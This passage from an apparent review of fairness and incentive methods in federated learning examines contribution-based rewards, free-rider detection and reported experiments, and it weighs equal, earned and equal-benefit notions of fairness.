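A participant with γ_i = 0.9 moves nine-tenths of the way to the shared model in each round, and one with γ_i = 0.3 moves three-tenths of the way. Every parameter moves part of the way, instead of some changing fully and others not at all. A low score does not always hurt a participant, because if it will only ever need to classify fours, a model close to its own may be the best one available.

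### Counting improvements as ratios

Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, modify the Shapley value to measure what a participant adds by ratios instead of differences. If a group's value rises from v to v′ when the participant joins, they count v′/v − 1 instead of v′ − v, or nothing if v is zero. They do this because raising a model's accuracy from 10 to 20% may matter more than raising it from 90 to 92%. Both versions favour the first improvement, by 5 to 1 with differences and 45 to 1 with ratios, so they are mistaken when they write that the ordinary Shapley value rewards the second more.

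A participant's reward is the value of its model, which they set at

(φ_i/φ_max)^ρ × v(N),

where v(N) is the value of the model trained by everybody and ρ lies between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0, everyone gets the best model, and with ρ = 1, rewards are proportional to Shapley values.

Measuring contributions by ratios rather than differences can greatly reduce a weak participant's reward. Suppose that one participant reaches 90% accuracy alone, another reaches 30%, and together they reach 95%. The weaker one's Shapley value is 23% of the stronger one's with differences but only 2.6% with ratios. At ρ = 1, the weaker participant would get a model with 21% accuracy with differences and 2.4% with ratios, both worse than its own model. It would benefit from joining only if ρ were below about 0.77 with differences or about 0.31 with ratios. The gap arises because the ratio version favors participants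 who greatly improve weak groups, as the stronger participant does here.

The formula specifies how good each model should be but not how to produce it. A server would still need a method such as masking or smaller networks to give one participant a model with 32% accuracy and another a model with 95%.

### More influence instead of a better model

Mukhtiar, Mahmood and Sheng (2026), in *CoRe-Fed*, also aim for what they call collaborative fairness, but their method gives everyone the same model. Contributions affect only a participant's weight in the aggregate, which is proportional to

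(1/f_i)^γ × σ(k × a_i).

Here f_i is the share of recent rounds in which participant i took part, and a_i is the cosine similarity between the features the network extracts from that participant's data and the group's average features. σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, and γ and k are settings.

With γ = 1, a participant who joined one of the last four rounds gets four times the weight of one who joined all four, if both participants' features agree equally well with the group's. If a_i is not negative, σ lies between one-half and one, so agreement can at most double a participant's weight. The formula therefore mainly helps participants who have been absent. This could make a shared model serve people more evenly, but it doesn't give better models to those who contribute more.

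### Free-riders and honest participants who look like them

A free-rider uploads worthless updates to get the group's model without sharing data or doing any training. Partial downloads already limit what it can gain, and CFFL and RFFL also remove participants whose reputation falls below a threshold. RFFL sets this threshold at 1/(3N), a third of an equal share among N participants, and never readmits those it removes.

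This works against free-riders who upload random numbers, because a random update with a million components is almost at right angles to the honest updates, with a typical cosine of about 0.001. When Xu and Lyu added such free-riders to ten honest participants, RFFL removed them within five rounds. Lyu and colleagues report that CFFL also always caught a single free-rider early.

Validation accuracy is less reliable for telling free-riders from honest participants when the honest ones have data from only a few classes. On a test covering all ten digits, a model that guesses at random is right about 10% of the time, and so is a model trained only on fours. Lyu and colleagues tried several thresholds and settled on a third of an equal share when participants differed in dataset size and a sixth when they differed in classes. With five participants, these are 0.067 and 0.033.

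In the first table of this section, the participant with one class has a reputation of 0.029 and would fail both tests. Lyu and colleagues report that all participants in their class-imbalanced split did better than alone, so their actual scores were probably closer together. This may be partly because CFFL, when participants upload only part of their updates, tests each upload on top of a combined model that already recognises other digits. But the margin is small, and a threshold low enough to keep honest participants with one class may also let in free-riders. Lyu and colleagues say more generally that a low threshold lets low contributors through, while a high one isolates too many participants. Removing an honest participant also harms the others if nobody else has its classes.

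Agreement with the group identifies honest participants only if most of the group is honest. Xu and Lyu tested RFFL against participants who deliberately labelled 1s as 7s. The method didn't reliably remove them, because their updates were still useful for the other digits. With 11 such participants and 10 honest ones, the honest participants' reputations fell until RFFL removed them instead. The best honest model still reached 93.5% accuracy, because the honest participants continued to train alone after their removal, unaffected by the false labels. High accuracy in such a test therefore doesn't show that the method removed the right participants.

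A free-rider could also do better than uploading random numbers by sending back the aggregate it downloaded in the previous round, which would score well whenever successive aggregates point in similar directions. It could also join under several names. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026), which tries to make honest reporting worthwhile, rules this out by assuming that each source submits only one dataset. In the example with X, Y and Z, Y might be X under a second name. Without Y, X and Z would both have a cosine of 0.71 and download the whole aggregate. Registering twice lets X keep its full download while cutting Z's in half.

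## What do experiments on the three splits show, and how far can they be trusted?

Xu and colleagues tested their 2021 reward method on the uniform (UNI), power-law (POW) and class-imbalance (CLA) splits. Later papers call the method CGSV, after the cosine gradient Shapley value it uses to score updates. Xu and colleagues compared it with FedAvg, with CFFL, which scores uploads on a validation set, and with q-FFL, which aims for similar accuracy across participants. They also compared it with two simpler baselines, size-weighted downloads, in which a participant's share of the aggregate is proportional to the size of its dataset, and round robin, in which participants take turns to download.

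All models faced the same test images. These are the results for ten participants, with mean accuracy in per cent and the best participant in brackets:

| Method | MNIST, UNI | MNIST, POW | MNIST, CLA | CIFAR-10, UNI | CIFAR-10, POW | CIFAR-10, CLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 91 (91) | 88 (92) | 53 (92) | 46 (47) | 43 (49) | 31 (44) |
| FedAvg | 93 (94) | 92 (94) | 53 (93) | 48 (48) | 47 (50) | 32 (47) |
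| q-FFL | 85 (91) | 27 (45) | 44 (64) | 41 (46) | 36 (36) | 22 (28) |
| CFFL | 90 (92) | 85 (90) | 34 (44) | 39 (41) | 35 (45) | 22 (40) |
| Size-weighted | 93 (94) | 92 (94) | 53 (93) | 48 (48) | 47 (50) | 32 (47) |
| Round robin | 94 (95) | 95 (95) | 64 (72) | 47 (59) | 49 (51) | 26 (29) |
| CGSV, β = 1 | 96 (97) | 94 (95) | 74 (95) | 61 (62) | 60 (62) | 35 (54) |

The fairness correlations between standalone and final accuracy, multiplied by 100, were:

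| Method | MNIST, UNI | MNIST, POW | MNIST, CLA | CIFAR-10, UNI | CIFAR-10, POW | CIFAR-10, CLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −46 | 55 | 24 | 18 | 97 | 99 |
| q-FFL | −45 | 39 | 22 | −18 | 51 | 94 |
| CFFL | 84 | 92 | 81 | 78 | 73 | 81 |
| Size-weighted | 89 | 99 | 65 | −23 | 92 | 45 |
| Round robin | 84 | 71 | −27 | 31 | 1 | 91 |
| CGSV, β = 1 | 94 | 96 | 95 | 99 | 99 | 100 |

Taken at face value, these results favour CGSV on both fairness and accuracy. Its correlation at β = 1 was at least 84 in all eleven settings of the main comparison, which also include MNIST with 20 participants and two text datasets. With ten participants and no real relationship, a correlation of 84 or more would occur about once in a thousand tries, so chance can't explain the whole series. CGSV's mean accuracy was also higher than FedAvg's in all eleven settings. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because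 the server gives more weight to participants with better data.

Participants' rewards differ much less under POW than under CLA. On MNIST, CGSV's mean accuracy is one point below its best participant's under POW and 21 points below under CLA. A correlation of 96 under POW therefore describes the ordering of models that mostly have nearly the same accuracy.

### Which models did the papers score?

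All participants in FedAvg receive the same model, so they should have equal accuracy on a common test set, which would make FedAvg's correlation undefined. But under CLA on MNIST, FedAvg's mean accuracy is 53% and its best participant reaches 93%, so these cannot be the accuracies of one shared model.

In the CFFL experiments, FedAvg's participants upload their updates and download the parameters one after another within each round, so each gets a slightly different version of the model. Lyu and colleagues call the differences in performance insignificant, but calculate the correlation from them. Under POW on MNIST, the correlation was 3 with five participants, −50 with ten and 60 with twenty. These values depend on small differences between successive versions of the model and are not evidence of how FedAvg rewards contributions.

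Insignificant differences can't explain a 40-point gap between the mean and the best participant. Wang and colleagues, who developed FedSAC, offer another explanation. In their experiments, each FedAvg participant trains the final shared model for one more epoch on its own data before the test, and they write that the CFFL and CGSV papers did the same. Lyu co-wrote all three papers, which makes the statement more credible, but it conflicts with the CFFL paper's description. The CGSV paper, its appendices and the instructions that Xu and colleagues published with their code don't specify which model was scored for FedAvg.

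FedAvg's mean accuracy under CLA is within one point of the standalone mean in all five settings that Xu and colleagues report, three on MNIST and two on CIFAR-10. This suggests extra local training, which would make each model forget the classes its owner lacks and bring its accuracy back towards the standalone level.

A second clue is that, under CLA, size-weighted downloads have the same spread in the table as FedAvg, with a mean of 53% and a best participant at 93%. Every participant has the same number of examples under CLA, so this rule sends them all the same update and their models should be identical. Something specific to each participant must therefore have entered the models before the test.

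This casts doubt on the largest accuracy gain in the table, from 53% with FedAvg to 74% with CGSV. CGSV's participants don't add their own updates separately, so their models can retain what was learned from the group about digits missing from their own data. If FedAvg's participants' models lost accuracy on those digits in a last epoch of local training, that epoch explains much of the 21-point gain. The relevant comparison is with the shared model before any such training, but Xu and colleagues don't report its accuracy under CLA.

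The free-rider test by Xu and Lyu gives an idea of how accurate that model can be on the other two splits. With FedAvg, all ten honest participants reached 97% accuracy on MNIST under both UNI and POW. In the paper's main results, without free-riders, FedAvg's mean accuracies are 93% and 92%. The free-riders' random uploads should not improve a model, so the two experiments must have trained or scored FedAvg differently. The participants' identical accuracies suggest that the free-rider test used the shared model unchanged.

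In that test FedAvg also did better than RFFL, Xu and Lyu's reward method. RFFL's honest participants averaged 92.5% under UNI and 92.1% under POW. Under POW, the smallest contributor had 86% and the two largest had 95%, so even the two largest would have been better off with FedAvg's shared model. In the main results RFFL did better than FedAvg, with 96% and 95%. RFFL's accuracy therefore also changed between the two experiments, and it was lower in this one possibly because the free-riders harmed it before the server removed them.

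Lyu and colleagues' results are consistent with the free-rider test. Under POW on MNIST, the best FedAvg participant reached 93.6, 95.3 and 96.3% accuracy with five, ten and twenty participants, while the best CFFL participant reached 91.8, 93.0 and 93.3%. If FedAvg's participants differed as little as Lyu and colleagues say, nearly every FedAvg participant had a better model than CFFL's top contributor.

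### How much do the correlations vary?

For ten participants, Xu and Lyu report FedAvg accuracies identical to those of Xu and colleagues, but different correlations. On MNIST, the correlation under POW is 77 in one paper and 55 in the other, and under CLA it is 65 and 24. On CIFAR-10 under POW, it is 41 and 97. When final models are almost equally accurate, differences too small to show in rounded accuracies can greatly change the correlation.

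The reward methods show an even larger discrepancy. With five participants under POW on MNIST, RFFL and CGSV at β = 2 both have a mean accuracy of 96% and a best participant at 97%, but RFFL's correlation is 98 and CGSV's is −34. With β = 1 or 1.5, CGSV's correlation in the same setting is above 99. Under CLA, where accuracies differ much more, the correlations are 99.6 for RFFL and 97.7 for CGSV.

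Some of the printed correlations may be wrong. For FedAvg on MNIST with 20 participants, Xu and Lyu report 3.85, −3.58 and 70.83, while Xu and colleagues report 0.85, −32.58 and 40.83. Each pair differs by one digit, which looks more like a copying error than separate runs. The CGSV paper also reports the same three FedAvg correlations, to two decimals, for CIFAR-10 with five and with ten participants, although the accuracies differ.

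A correlation from so few participants would be uncertain even without such errors. If they were a random sample from a larger population, an approximate 95% interval for a correlation r among K participants would run between

tanh[artanh(r) − 1.96/√(K − 3)] and tanh[artanh(r) + 1.96/√(K − 3)],

where artanh is the inverse of the hyperbolic tangent. Multiplied by 100, the intervals are:

| Measured correlation | 5 participants | 10 participants | 20 participants |
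|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −88 to 88 | −63 to 63 | −44 to 44 |
| 55 | −65 to 96 | −12 to 88 | 14 to 80 |
| 95 | 42 to 100 | 80 to 99 | 88 to 98 |

With ten participants, a score of 95 is clearly above zero, but it doesn't justify ranking a method above another that scores 90. The formula is only a rough guide here because the experimenters chose the participants' dataset sizes and class counts deliberately. Repeated runs would be more informative, but Xu and colleagues report no error bars, and they fixed all random seeds, so rerunning their code on the same machine should return the same numbers.

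Wang and colleagues ran each experiment with five seeds. Under the power-law split (POW) with ten participants, the standard deviation of FedAvg's correlation across runs was 24 to 27, compared with at most 1.5 for the reward methods. So the correlation can be stable when a method gives participants clearly different models.

A stable correlation can still come from the scoring procedure. With 20 participants under the power-law split on CIFAR-10, FedAvg's correlation was −41 with a standard deviation of 3. Large participants take more steps in the extra epoch and may move further from a good shared model, which would make them score lower than small ones.

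Under the uniform split (UNI), the correlation mostly reflects chance differences in standalone accuracy. Size-weighted downloads and FedAvg should both produce equal models on this split, yet their correlations are 89 and −46. CGSV's correlation of 94 under UNI is therefore not evidence that it rewards contributions.

### Why did q-FFL reach only 27%?

The most striking failure on MNIST is q-FFL's mean accuracy of 27% under POW. Xu and colleagues say that equalising losses may be unsuitable when participants' data differ. They also suggest that q-FFL is meant to do well on each participant's own kind of data, whereas they tested it on a common task.

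This could matter under CLA, but it does not explain the result under POW. All participants there have images from the same pool, so a model that works well for one should work well for the others, and making their accuracy equal should not require losing two-thirds of it.

The value of q makes the explanation even less likely. Xu and Lyu, who report the same q-FFL accuracies, used q = 0.1. At that value, a participant with ten times another's loss gets only about 1.26 times the weight per example (10^0.1). This weighting is close to that of the ordinary objective, with which FedAvg reached 92%.

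Poor training is the more plausible cause. On the movie reviews, q-FFL reached 12%, while participants training alone averaged 47%. The usual algorithm for q-FFL shortens the server's step when participants send long updates, which the largest participants in a power-law split tend to do, so the model may not have finished training after 60 rounds. Neither paper investigates this possibility. Xu and Lyu say they used either default settings or a grid search for the methods they compared.

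Wang and colleagues' reruns support this reading. Under POW with ten participants, q-FFL's best participant reached 46.2% on CIFAR-10, 69.6% on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and 85.4% on Fashion-MNIST, which is 2.1 to 4.6 points below FedAvg's results. q-FFL did much worse on Dirichlet splits. Wang and colleagues blame this on giving every participant the same model, but FedAvg also does that and did well on the same splits.

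CFFL also did badly in Xu and colleagues' experiments. With five participants on MNIST, its mean accuracy was between 21 and 27% on the three splits, and its correlation under POW was 18. In the original CFFL paper, the best participant reached 91.8% with the same number of images, and the correlation was 99 or higher. The network was different, but a two-layer network of either kind can learn MNIST. The low accuracies of q-FFL and CFFL therefore aren't evidence that CGSV's approach is better.

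### Which findings hold up in other experiments?

The FedSAC experiments cover POW and CLA but not UNI. Each cell gives the fairness correlation, then the accuracy of the best participant in per cent, averaged over five runs with ten participants:

| Method | CIFAR-10, POW | CIFAR-10, CLA | Fashion-MNIST, POW | Fashion-MNIST, CLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | – / 41.2 | – / 37.5 | – / 84.4 | – / 82.5 |
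| FedAvg | 15 / 48.4 | 85 / 42.6 | −20 / 87.6 | 78 / 85.4 |
| q-FFL | 35 / 46.2 | 99 / 41.4 | 43 / 85.4 | 89 / 82.9 |
| CFFL | 94 / 47.9 | 90 / 42.1 | 91 / 87.4 | 87 / 85.3 |
| CGSV | 91 / 34.6 | 91 / 39.3 | 95 / 83.2 | 74 / 82.4 |
| FedSAC | 99 / 48.6 | 99 / 44.2 | 96 / 87.9 | 99 / 85.6 |

Under POW, the reward methods again order participants by contribution and the others do not, so that part of the original claim still holds. However, Wang and colleagues gave every reward method the participants' actual contributions, defined as standalone accuracies, instead of letting it estimate them. The correlation therefore compares a method's results with the contributions it was given. It shows that partial downloads and smaller networks can produce graded models, but not that a server could determine which model each participant deserves.

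Under CLA, a method can score a high correlation without rewarding contributions. q-FFL does not try to reward them, yet it scored 99 on CIFAR-10, above both CFFL and CGSV. Local training before the test probably produces the high correlation, since participants with few classes lose the most accuracy when they train on their own data again. To separate the effect of rewards from that of local training, experimenters would have to score FedAvg's participants in the same way as those of the other methods, with and without the last epoch.

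CGSV's advantage in accuracy did not recur. Its best participant did worse than FedAvg's under both splits on all three datasets, including SVHN. On CIFAR-10 under POW, CGSV's best participant was 6.6 points less accurate than the best participant training alone. For each method, Wang and colleagues picked the settings with the highest correlation, which may have lowered CGSV's accuracy. FedSAC's best participant beat FedAvg's by 0.2 to 2.3 points, so a top contributor gained little over the ordinary shared model.

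Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison under POW in 2025, with ten participants and three runs. They tested participants on their own data and added their own method, FedAKD. In FedAKD, each participant keeps a personal model and trains it to imitate the shared model as well as to fit its own data. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent and the correlation with its standard deviation:

| Method | Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | Fashion-MNIST, correlation | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, correlation |
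|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 86.3 | – | 45.4 | – |
| FedAvg | 91.2 | 45 ± 4 | 64.0 | 4 ± 26 |
| CFFL | 87.8 | 34 ± 15 | 53.9 | 46 ± 31 |
| CGSV | 91.2 | 38 ± 14 | 66.7 | 36 ± 26 |
| FedSAC | 89.5 | 28 ± 8 | 54.6 | 62 ± 12 |
| FedAKD | 93.5 | 71 ± 6 | 71.0 | 88 ± 2 |

The correlations of CFFL, CGSV and FedSAC are between 28 and 62 here, whereas they were above 90 under POW in the FedSAC experiments. On Fashion-MNIST, all three are below FedAvg's. Of the three, only CGSV matches or exceeds FedAvg's mean accuracy. It is 2.7 points higher on CIFAR-10 and practically equal on Fashion-MNIST.

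Some of the drop comes from the experiment's design. Yu and colleagues used 70% of each dataset for training, so even the smallest participant had about 1,700 Fashion-MNIST images. The best standalone accuracy on that dataset was less than two points above the mean. If they divided the test images the same way as the training images, the smallest participant had about 480, and chance alone would give its accuracy a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the differences in contribution would be hardly larger than the noise. An unusually easy test set also raises both a participant's standalone and final accuracy, which could explain FedAvg's correlation of 45.

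FedAKD had the highest correlation, although it does not estimate contributions. Its personal models learn partly from each participant's own data, so a participant who does well training alone also tends to do well after federated training. This is another reason not to treat a high correlation as proof that a server has rewarded participants for their contributions.

The same team also tested the reward methods on hospital records, using as participants the 50 US states, whose data differ naturally. The correlations of CFFL, CGSV and FedSAC were 53, 46 and 71, compared with −13 for FedAvg, so under the reward methods, states that did better alone tended to get better models. But the three methods' mean accuracies were 69.6, 69.3 and 68.3%, below the 70.4% that states averaged by training alone. FedAvg's mean, 70.1%, was also below that.

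## Should participants get equal accuracy, accuracy they have earned, or equal benefit?

The right aim depends partly on why the participants' data differ. Carey and Wu (2025), in *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification*, imagine three hospitals that train a shared model to classify brain tumours in MRI scans. If hospital A's images are poor because it received less money for scanners, they suggest that the model should work equally well at all three hospitals. If A had the same money as the others but chose to spend less on imaging, they suggest that the model should work better for B and C. A's images and the updates it computes from them could be identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from the data alone which case applies.

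Carey and Wu's own method has the same ambiguity. It estimates the amount of noise in each participant's data that no amount of training could remove. An operator can read a high value as a disadvantage and give that participant more weight, or as a small contribution and give it less. A person has to choose which of these policies the algorithm carries out.

### Equal accuracy

Those who favor equal accuracy see the model as a service. Patients do not choose their hospital's scanner or how many similar patients it has treated, and higher average accuracy elsewhere does not compensate them for a wrong diagnosis. Donahue and Kleinberg (2023), in *Fairness in model-sharing games*, add that a hospital may have few records because of past discrimination or poor access to technology. In that case, sharing a model should narrow the gap between hospitals. They even consider giving the poorer hospital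 the lower error, to begin to make up for its lack of resources.

The main objection to equality is that it can come from making some participants worse off without helping anyone, which critics call levelling down. A defender can answer by giving priority to the worst-served participants instead of demanding equality. Carey and Wu connect this with the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they help the least advantaged. In another of their examples, rural hospital A sees too few patients to train a good model, while hospitals B and C could each train one alone. B and C join to help A, and the arrangement succeeds if A's model improves, even if it remains worse than theirs.

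AFL follows this principle, and q-FFL partly follows it. When these methods prioritize a participant with noisy data, as in the coin-flip example, they can harm the others a lot and help that participant very little.

### Earned accuracy

Rewarding contributions makes most sense when participants can decide how much data to collect. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, analyse this decision. Each participant collects m examples at a cost of c each and wants to maximise a(m) − cm, its accuracy minus its costs. One of their formulas for accuracy is

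a(m) = a_opt − 2√(k/m),

where a_opt is the best achievable accuracy and k measures how hard the task is. A participant working alone stops when another example would add less accuracy than it costs, which happens at m = k^(1/3) c^(−2/3).

Suppose a_opt is 1, k is 25 and c is 0.000005, so that 1,000 examples cost as much as half a percentage point of accuracy is worth. A participant working alone would collect 10,000 examples and reach 90% accuracy. If ten such participants pool their data and all receive the resulting model, they collect only 10,000 examples between them, because any further example would cost its collector more than the added accuracy is worth to that participant. The shared model therefore reaches 90% accuracy, when it would have reached 96.8% if each participant had still collected 10,000 examples. If costs differ, only the participant with the lowest cost collects anything.

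Karimireddy and colleagues prevent this by tying each participant's accuracy to its contribution. In the example, the server could give a participant only its standalone accuracy for its first 10,000 examples, then add slightly more than half a percentage point for every further 1,000, up to the accuracy of the pooled model. Collecting more would always be worthwhile, so each participant would collect about 26,000 examples and all ten would reach 98%.

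The participants themselves gain almost nothing from this arrangement. Each spends the equivalent of 13 points on data, which leaves 85 points after costs, the same as when working alone. If they had free-ridden and split the 10,000 examples evenly, each would have kept 89.5. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that more data brings the greatest long-term benefit to society, which is plausible for their example of self-driving cars, where a better model could save the lives of people outside the companies.

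One argument against earned accuracy is that a model, unlike money, can be copied for nothing, as Filter and colleagues point out. Karimireddy and colleagues agree that, leaving privacy aside, free access is best once the data exist. Holding back accuracy is then justified only if it changes what participants collect or share in future. The experiments with CFFL and CGSV, which reward participants with partial downloads, used fixed datasets, so they can't show whether it does. A bank could respond that a competitor may use its copy to win the bank's customers. This objection is strong between rivals in one market, but much weaker between public hospitals in different regions.

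Another reply is that participants often can't choose their data. A hospital can collect more scans, but not of a tumour that doesn't occur in its region. In another scenario from Carey and Wu, each region has only some tumour types, and the hospitals join to get a model with high overall accuracy across all types. The incentive argument hardly applies to this case because Karimireddy and colleagues assume that everyone draws examples from the same distribution. That assumption fits a power-law split (POW), but not a class-imbalance split (CLA).

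Rewarding participants strictly by contribution can also leave some worse off than if they had trained alone. Filter and colleagues require that a participant whose data add nothing to any other group get a worthless model. Suppose a large hospital already holds all of a small clinic's records. The clinic reaches 60% accuracy alone, the hospital reaches 90%, and the two together also reach 90%. This rule would give the clinic a worthless model, which contradicts Filter and colleagues' other requirement that nobody receive less than they could achieve alone.

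### Rewards that become equal over time

*Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that rewards larger contributions only temporarily, so that participants who start with an advantage don't keep increasing it. Participants who contribute more get the newest version of the model more often, but everyone eventually gets the final one. The method is meant for long collaborations in which new data keep arriving, such as those between hospitals that collect scans over several months.

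At first the server only estimates contributions, from how well each participant's updates agree with the combined update. It averages these estimates over many rounds until a statistical test no longer finds them changing. From then on, it makes k random draws per round, and those drawn download the latest model. In each draw, participant i has the probability

p_i = exp(ψ_i/β) / Σ_j exp(ψ_j/β),

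where ψ_i is its estimated contribution. A large β makes the chances nearly equal, and a small β favours high contributors.

A participant's chance of being drawn at least once in a round is q_i = 1 − (1 − p_i)^k, so its model is on average (1 − q_i)/q_i rounds old. (Lin and colleagues' formula is larger by a factor of 1/q_i but ranks participants in the same order.) The table gives this average age for ten participants whose contributions are in the ratio 1 : 2 : … : 10 and add up to one, with four draws per round.

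| β | Lowest contributor, rounds behind | Highest contributor, rounds behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 1,500 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Lin and colleagues prove that participants who contribute more can expect to reach a good model sooner. They also prove that, as the required precision increases, the time to reach such a model grows at the same rate for every participant, provided that the lowest contributor is not left behind for longer than the server's model takes to converge. This equality is loose, since one participant may still take several times as long as another. At β = 0.02, the condition on the lowest contributor would fail in practice, because their training runs on images lasted only 130 to 150 rounds.

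In the experiments, the rewards for contributing more data were small. With 30 participants and a power-law split of MNIST, the best model had an average accuracy of 65.4% over training and the worst 64.3%. When participants trained alone, the best averaged 64.6% and the worst 39.2%. The participant that did worst alone therefore gained about 25 points by joining, while the one that did best gained less than one. All these accuracies are low partly because each participant trained on only three images per round. Dataset size and model quality had a correlation of 0.79, but the models differed by only about one point. Such a small advantage probably would not persuade a bank to share expensive data.

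The usable range of β also seems narrower than Lin and colleagues recommend. They suggest values from 1/150 to 1, based on tests in which they added different amounts of noise to participants' data. On MNIST, the correlation between data quality and reward was 0.71 at β = 1/100 but only 0.12 at β = 1/10. None of the five datasets had a correlation above 0.12 at β = 1/10, so the rewards had practically disappeared.

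The method has not been properly tested on participants with different numbers of classes. In one experiment each participant had only two of the ten digits, and the highest final accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 75.4% when everyone had all ten. Because all participants had the same number of classes, the experiment doesn't show how one with a single class would fare among others with many. The only participant with a rare class, like Z in the earlier example, could also get a low score and wait longest.

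### Equal benefit

A third aim is to compare each participant's result with what it could have achieved alone. *FOCUS* (2022) defined fairness in this way for federated learning, and Erraji and colleagues later built a method around it for a single shared model. If F_k* is the lowest loss that any model of the chosen kind can reach on participant k's data, its loss gap is

r_k(w) = F_k(w) − F_k*.

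Erraji and colleagues want these gaps to be similar. They object to equal losses because of a fact that takes two lines to prove:

- Suppose that model w gives every participant the same loss, c.
- For every participant j, c = F_j(w) ≥ F_j*, so c is at least as high as the largest F_j*.

Equalizing losses therefore raises everyone's loss to at least the lowest loss that the participant with the hardest data could reach alone. In the earlier example, where noise keeps B's loss at 0.3 or above, the two losses are equal at w = 0.65. A's loss gap is then 0.42 and B's is 0.12, so A bears most of the burden of B's noise. The gaps are equal at w = 0.5, where both are 0.25.

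### How EAGLE evens out loss gaps

EAGLE, the method of Erraji and colleagues, minimises the mean loss plus 2λ times the variance of the loss gaps. The setting λ controls how much evenness matters, and λ = 0 gives the ordinary objective with equal weights. In training, the penalty multiplies the gradient of participant k's loss by

1 + 4λK(r_k − r̄)/(K − 1),

where K is the number of participants and r̄ is their mean gap. Participants with above-average gaps get a weight above one. The server updates the weights once per round from the gaps that participants report. It also rescales the weights as a group, because large changes in them would act like sudden changes in the learning rate and could make training unstable.

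The formula can produce negative weights. In the example at w = 0.1, A's gap is 0.01 and B's is 0.81. With λ = 0.5, B's weight is 2.6 and A's is −0.6, so A takes steps that increase its own loss. This may be reasonable when it lets the model move towards B, but the variance also falls if A gets worse and B gains nothing.

The table gives results for a small neural network on two datasets. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, here divided among ten participants by a Dirichlet split with α = 0.1. DirtyMNIST contains clear and ambiguous digits, and the share of ambiguous ones rises from 0 to 100% across five participants. Erraji and colleagues measured the gaps on held-out data, comparing the shared model with the one each participant trained alone. A negative gap means the shared model is better for that participant.

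| Dataset | Method | Largest gap | Smallest gap | Variance of gaps | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | FedAvg | 0.294 | −0.512 | 0.047 | 84.4 |
| EMNIST | AFL | 0.144 | −0.497 | 0.036 | 84.3 |
| EMNIST | q-FFL, q = 1 | 0.097 | −0.473 | 0.028 | 83.5 |
| EMNIST | EAGLE, λ = 1 | 0.063 | −0.348 | 0.013 | 84.4 |
| EMNIST | EAGLE, λ = 5 | 0.192 | −0.268 | 0.017 | 82.8 |
| DirtyMNIST | FedAvg | −0.083 | −0.877 | 0.081 | 88.9 |
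| DirtyMNIST | AFL | −0.016 | −0.822 | 0.083 | 88.2 |
| DirtyMNIST | EAGLE, λ = 0.3 | −0.099 | −0.896 | 0.086 | 89.7 |
| DirtyMNIST | EAGLE, λ = 1 | −0.002 | −0.506 | 0.034 | 84.3 |
| DirtyMNIST | EAGLE, λ = 3 | 0.322 | 0.140 | 0.005 | 81.8 |

On EMNIST, EAGLE with λ = 1 reduced the largest gap from 0.294 to 0.063, as intended. Accuracy stayed the same, although the participant that benefited most from FedAvg lost some of its advantage. The improvement was less certain with a linear model, where the largest gap fell from 0.106 to 0.073 but varied by more than 0.1 between runs.

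On DirtyMNIST, no setting both evened out the loss gaps and helped the worst-served participant. With λ = 0.3, everyone did slightly better than under FedAvg, but the variance did not fall. With λ = 3, the gaps were almost equal because the shared model was worse than training alone for every participant. Equalising loss gaps can therefore level down too. Erraji and colleagues acknowledge this and advise choosing λ carefully. An operator could also reject any setting that leaves a participant worse off than training alone.

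### What if a participant has too little data to know its best loss?

EAGLE needs F_k* for every participant, but its exact value is unknown. To estimate it, Erraji and colleagues split each participant's data into a training and a validation set. The participant trains alone until its loss stops improving or it reaches a maximum number of epochs, and its validation loss is the estimate. This training has a single optimum for their linear models, but with neural networks it may stop at a poor solution. They leave better strategies to future work.

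The estimate of a participant's best loss is least reliable for the participants who most need protection. A participant with few examples will train a poor local model, so the estimate will be too high, its gap will look too small, and EAGLE will give it too little weight. A small validation set also adds chance error. The smallest participant in the ten-way POW example has about 205 images, so setting aside a fifth for validation would provide 41. If losses on individual images had a standard deviation of 1, the average over 41 images would have a standard error of about 0.16, more than twice EAGLE's largest gap on EMNIST at λ = 1. Testing the shared and local models on the same images cancels only some of this error.

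A participant could also gain by understating its best loss. If B reported a best loss of zero when its true minimum is 0.3, the server would move the model from w = 0.5 to w = 0.65, the equal-loss solution that the method was meant to avoid.

### How unequal do errors become when sample sizes differ?

Donahue and Kleinberg study what happens under ordinary averaging, without any correction for fairness. They use a model that they introduced in 2021, in which each participant wants to estimate its own true mean, such as the usual number of coronavirus cases per day in its town. Participant j has n_j noisy observations. The noise has an average variance of μ, and the true means vary between participants with variance σ². If the server averages everybody's estimates by size, the expected squared error of participant j is

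μ/N + σ² [Σ_{i≠j} n_i² + (N − n_j)²]/N²,

where N is the total number of observations. The term μ/N is the remaining noise, and the rest arises because other participants have different means. Alone, participant j would have an error of μ/n_j.

The table applies the formulas to a small participant with 6 observations and a larger partner, with μ = 10 and σ² = 1, the values Donahue and Kleinberg use.

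| Partner's observations | Small: alone | Small: shared | Partner: alone | Partner: shared | Ratio of shared errors | Upper bound on ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.67 | 1.57 | 0.500 | 0.491 | 3.2 | 5 |
| 30 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 5.0 | 7 |
| 40 | 1.67 | 1.73 | 0.250 | 0.251 | 6.9 | 9 |

The upper bound in the last column comes from their theorem on equality. If the largest participant has at most c × μ/σ² observations, no participant's error can be more than 2c + 1 times another's. The ratio is highest when there are two participants and one has almost no data. The shared estimate then comes almost entirely from the larger participant's n observations, and that participant's error is μ/n. The other's error is higher by 2σ², the variance of the difference between two independent true means. The ratio is therefore 1 + 2σ²n/μ, which equals 2c + 1 when n = c × μ/σ², so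 no lower general bound is possible.

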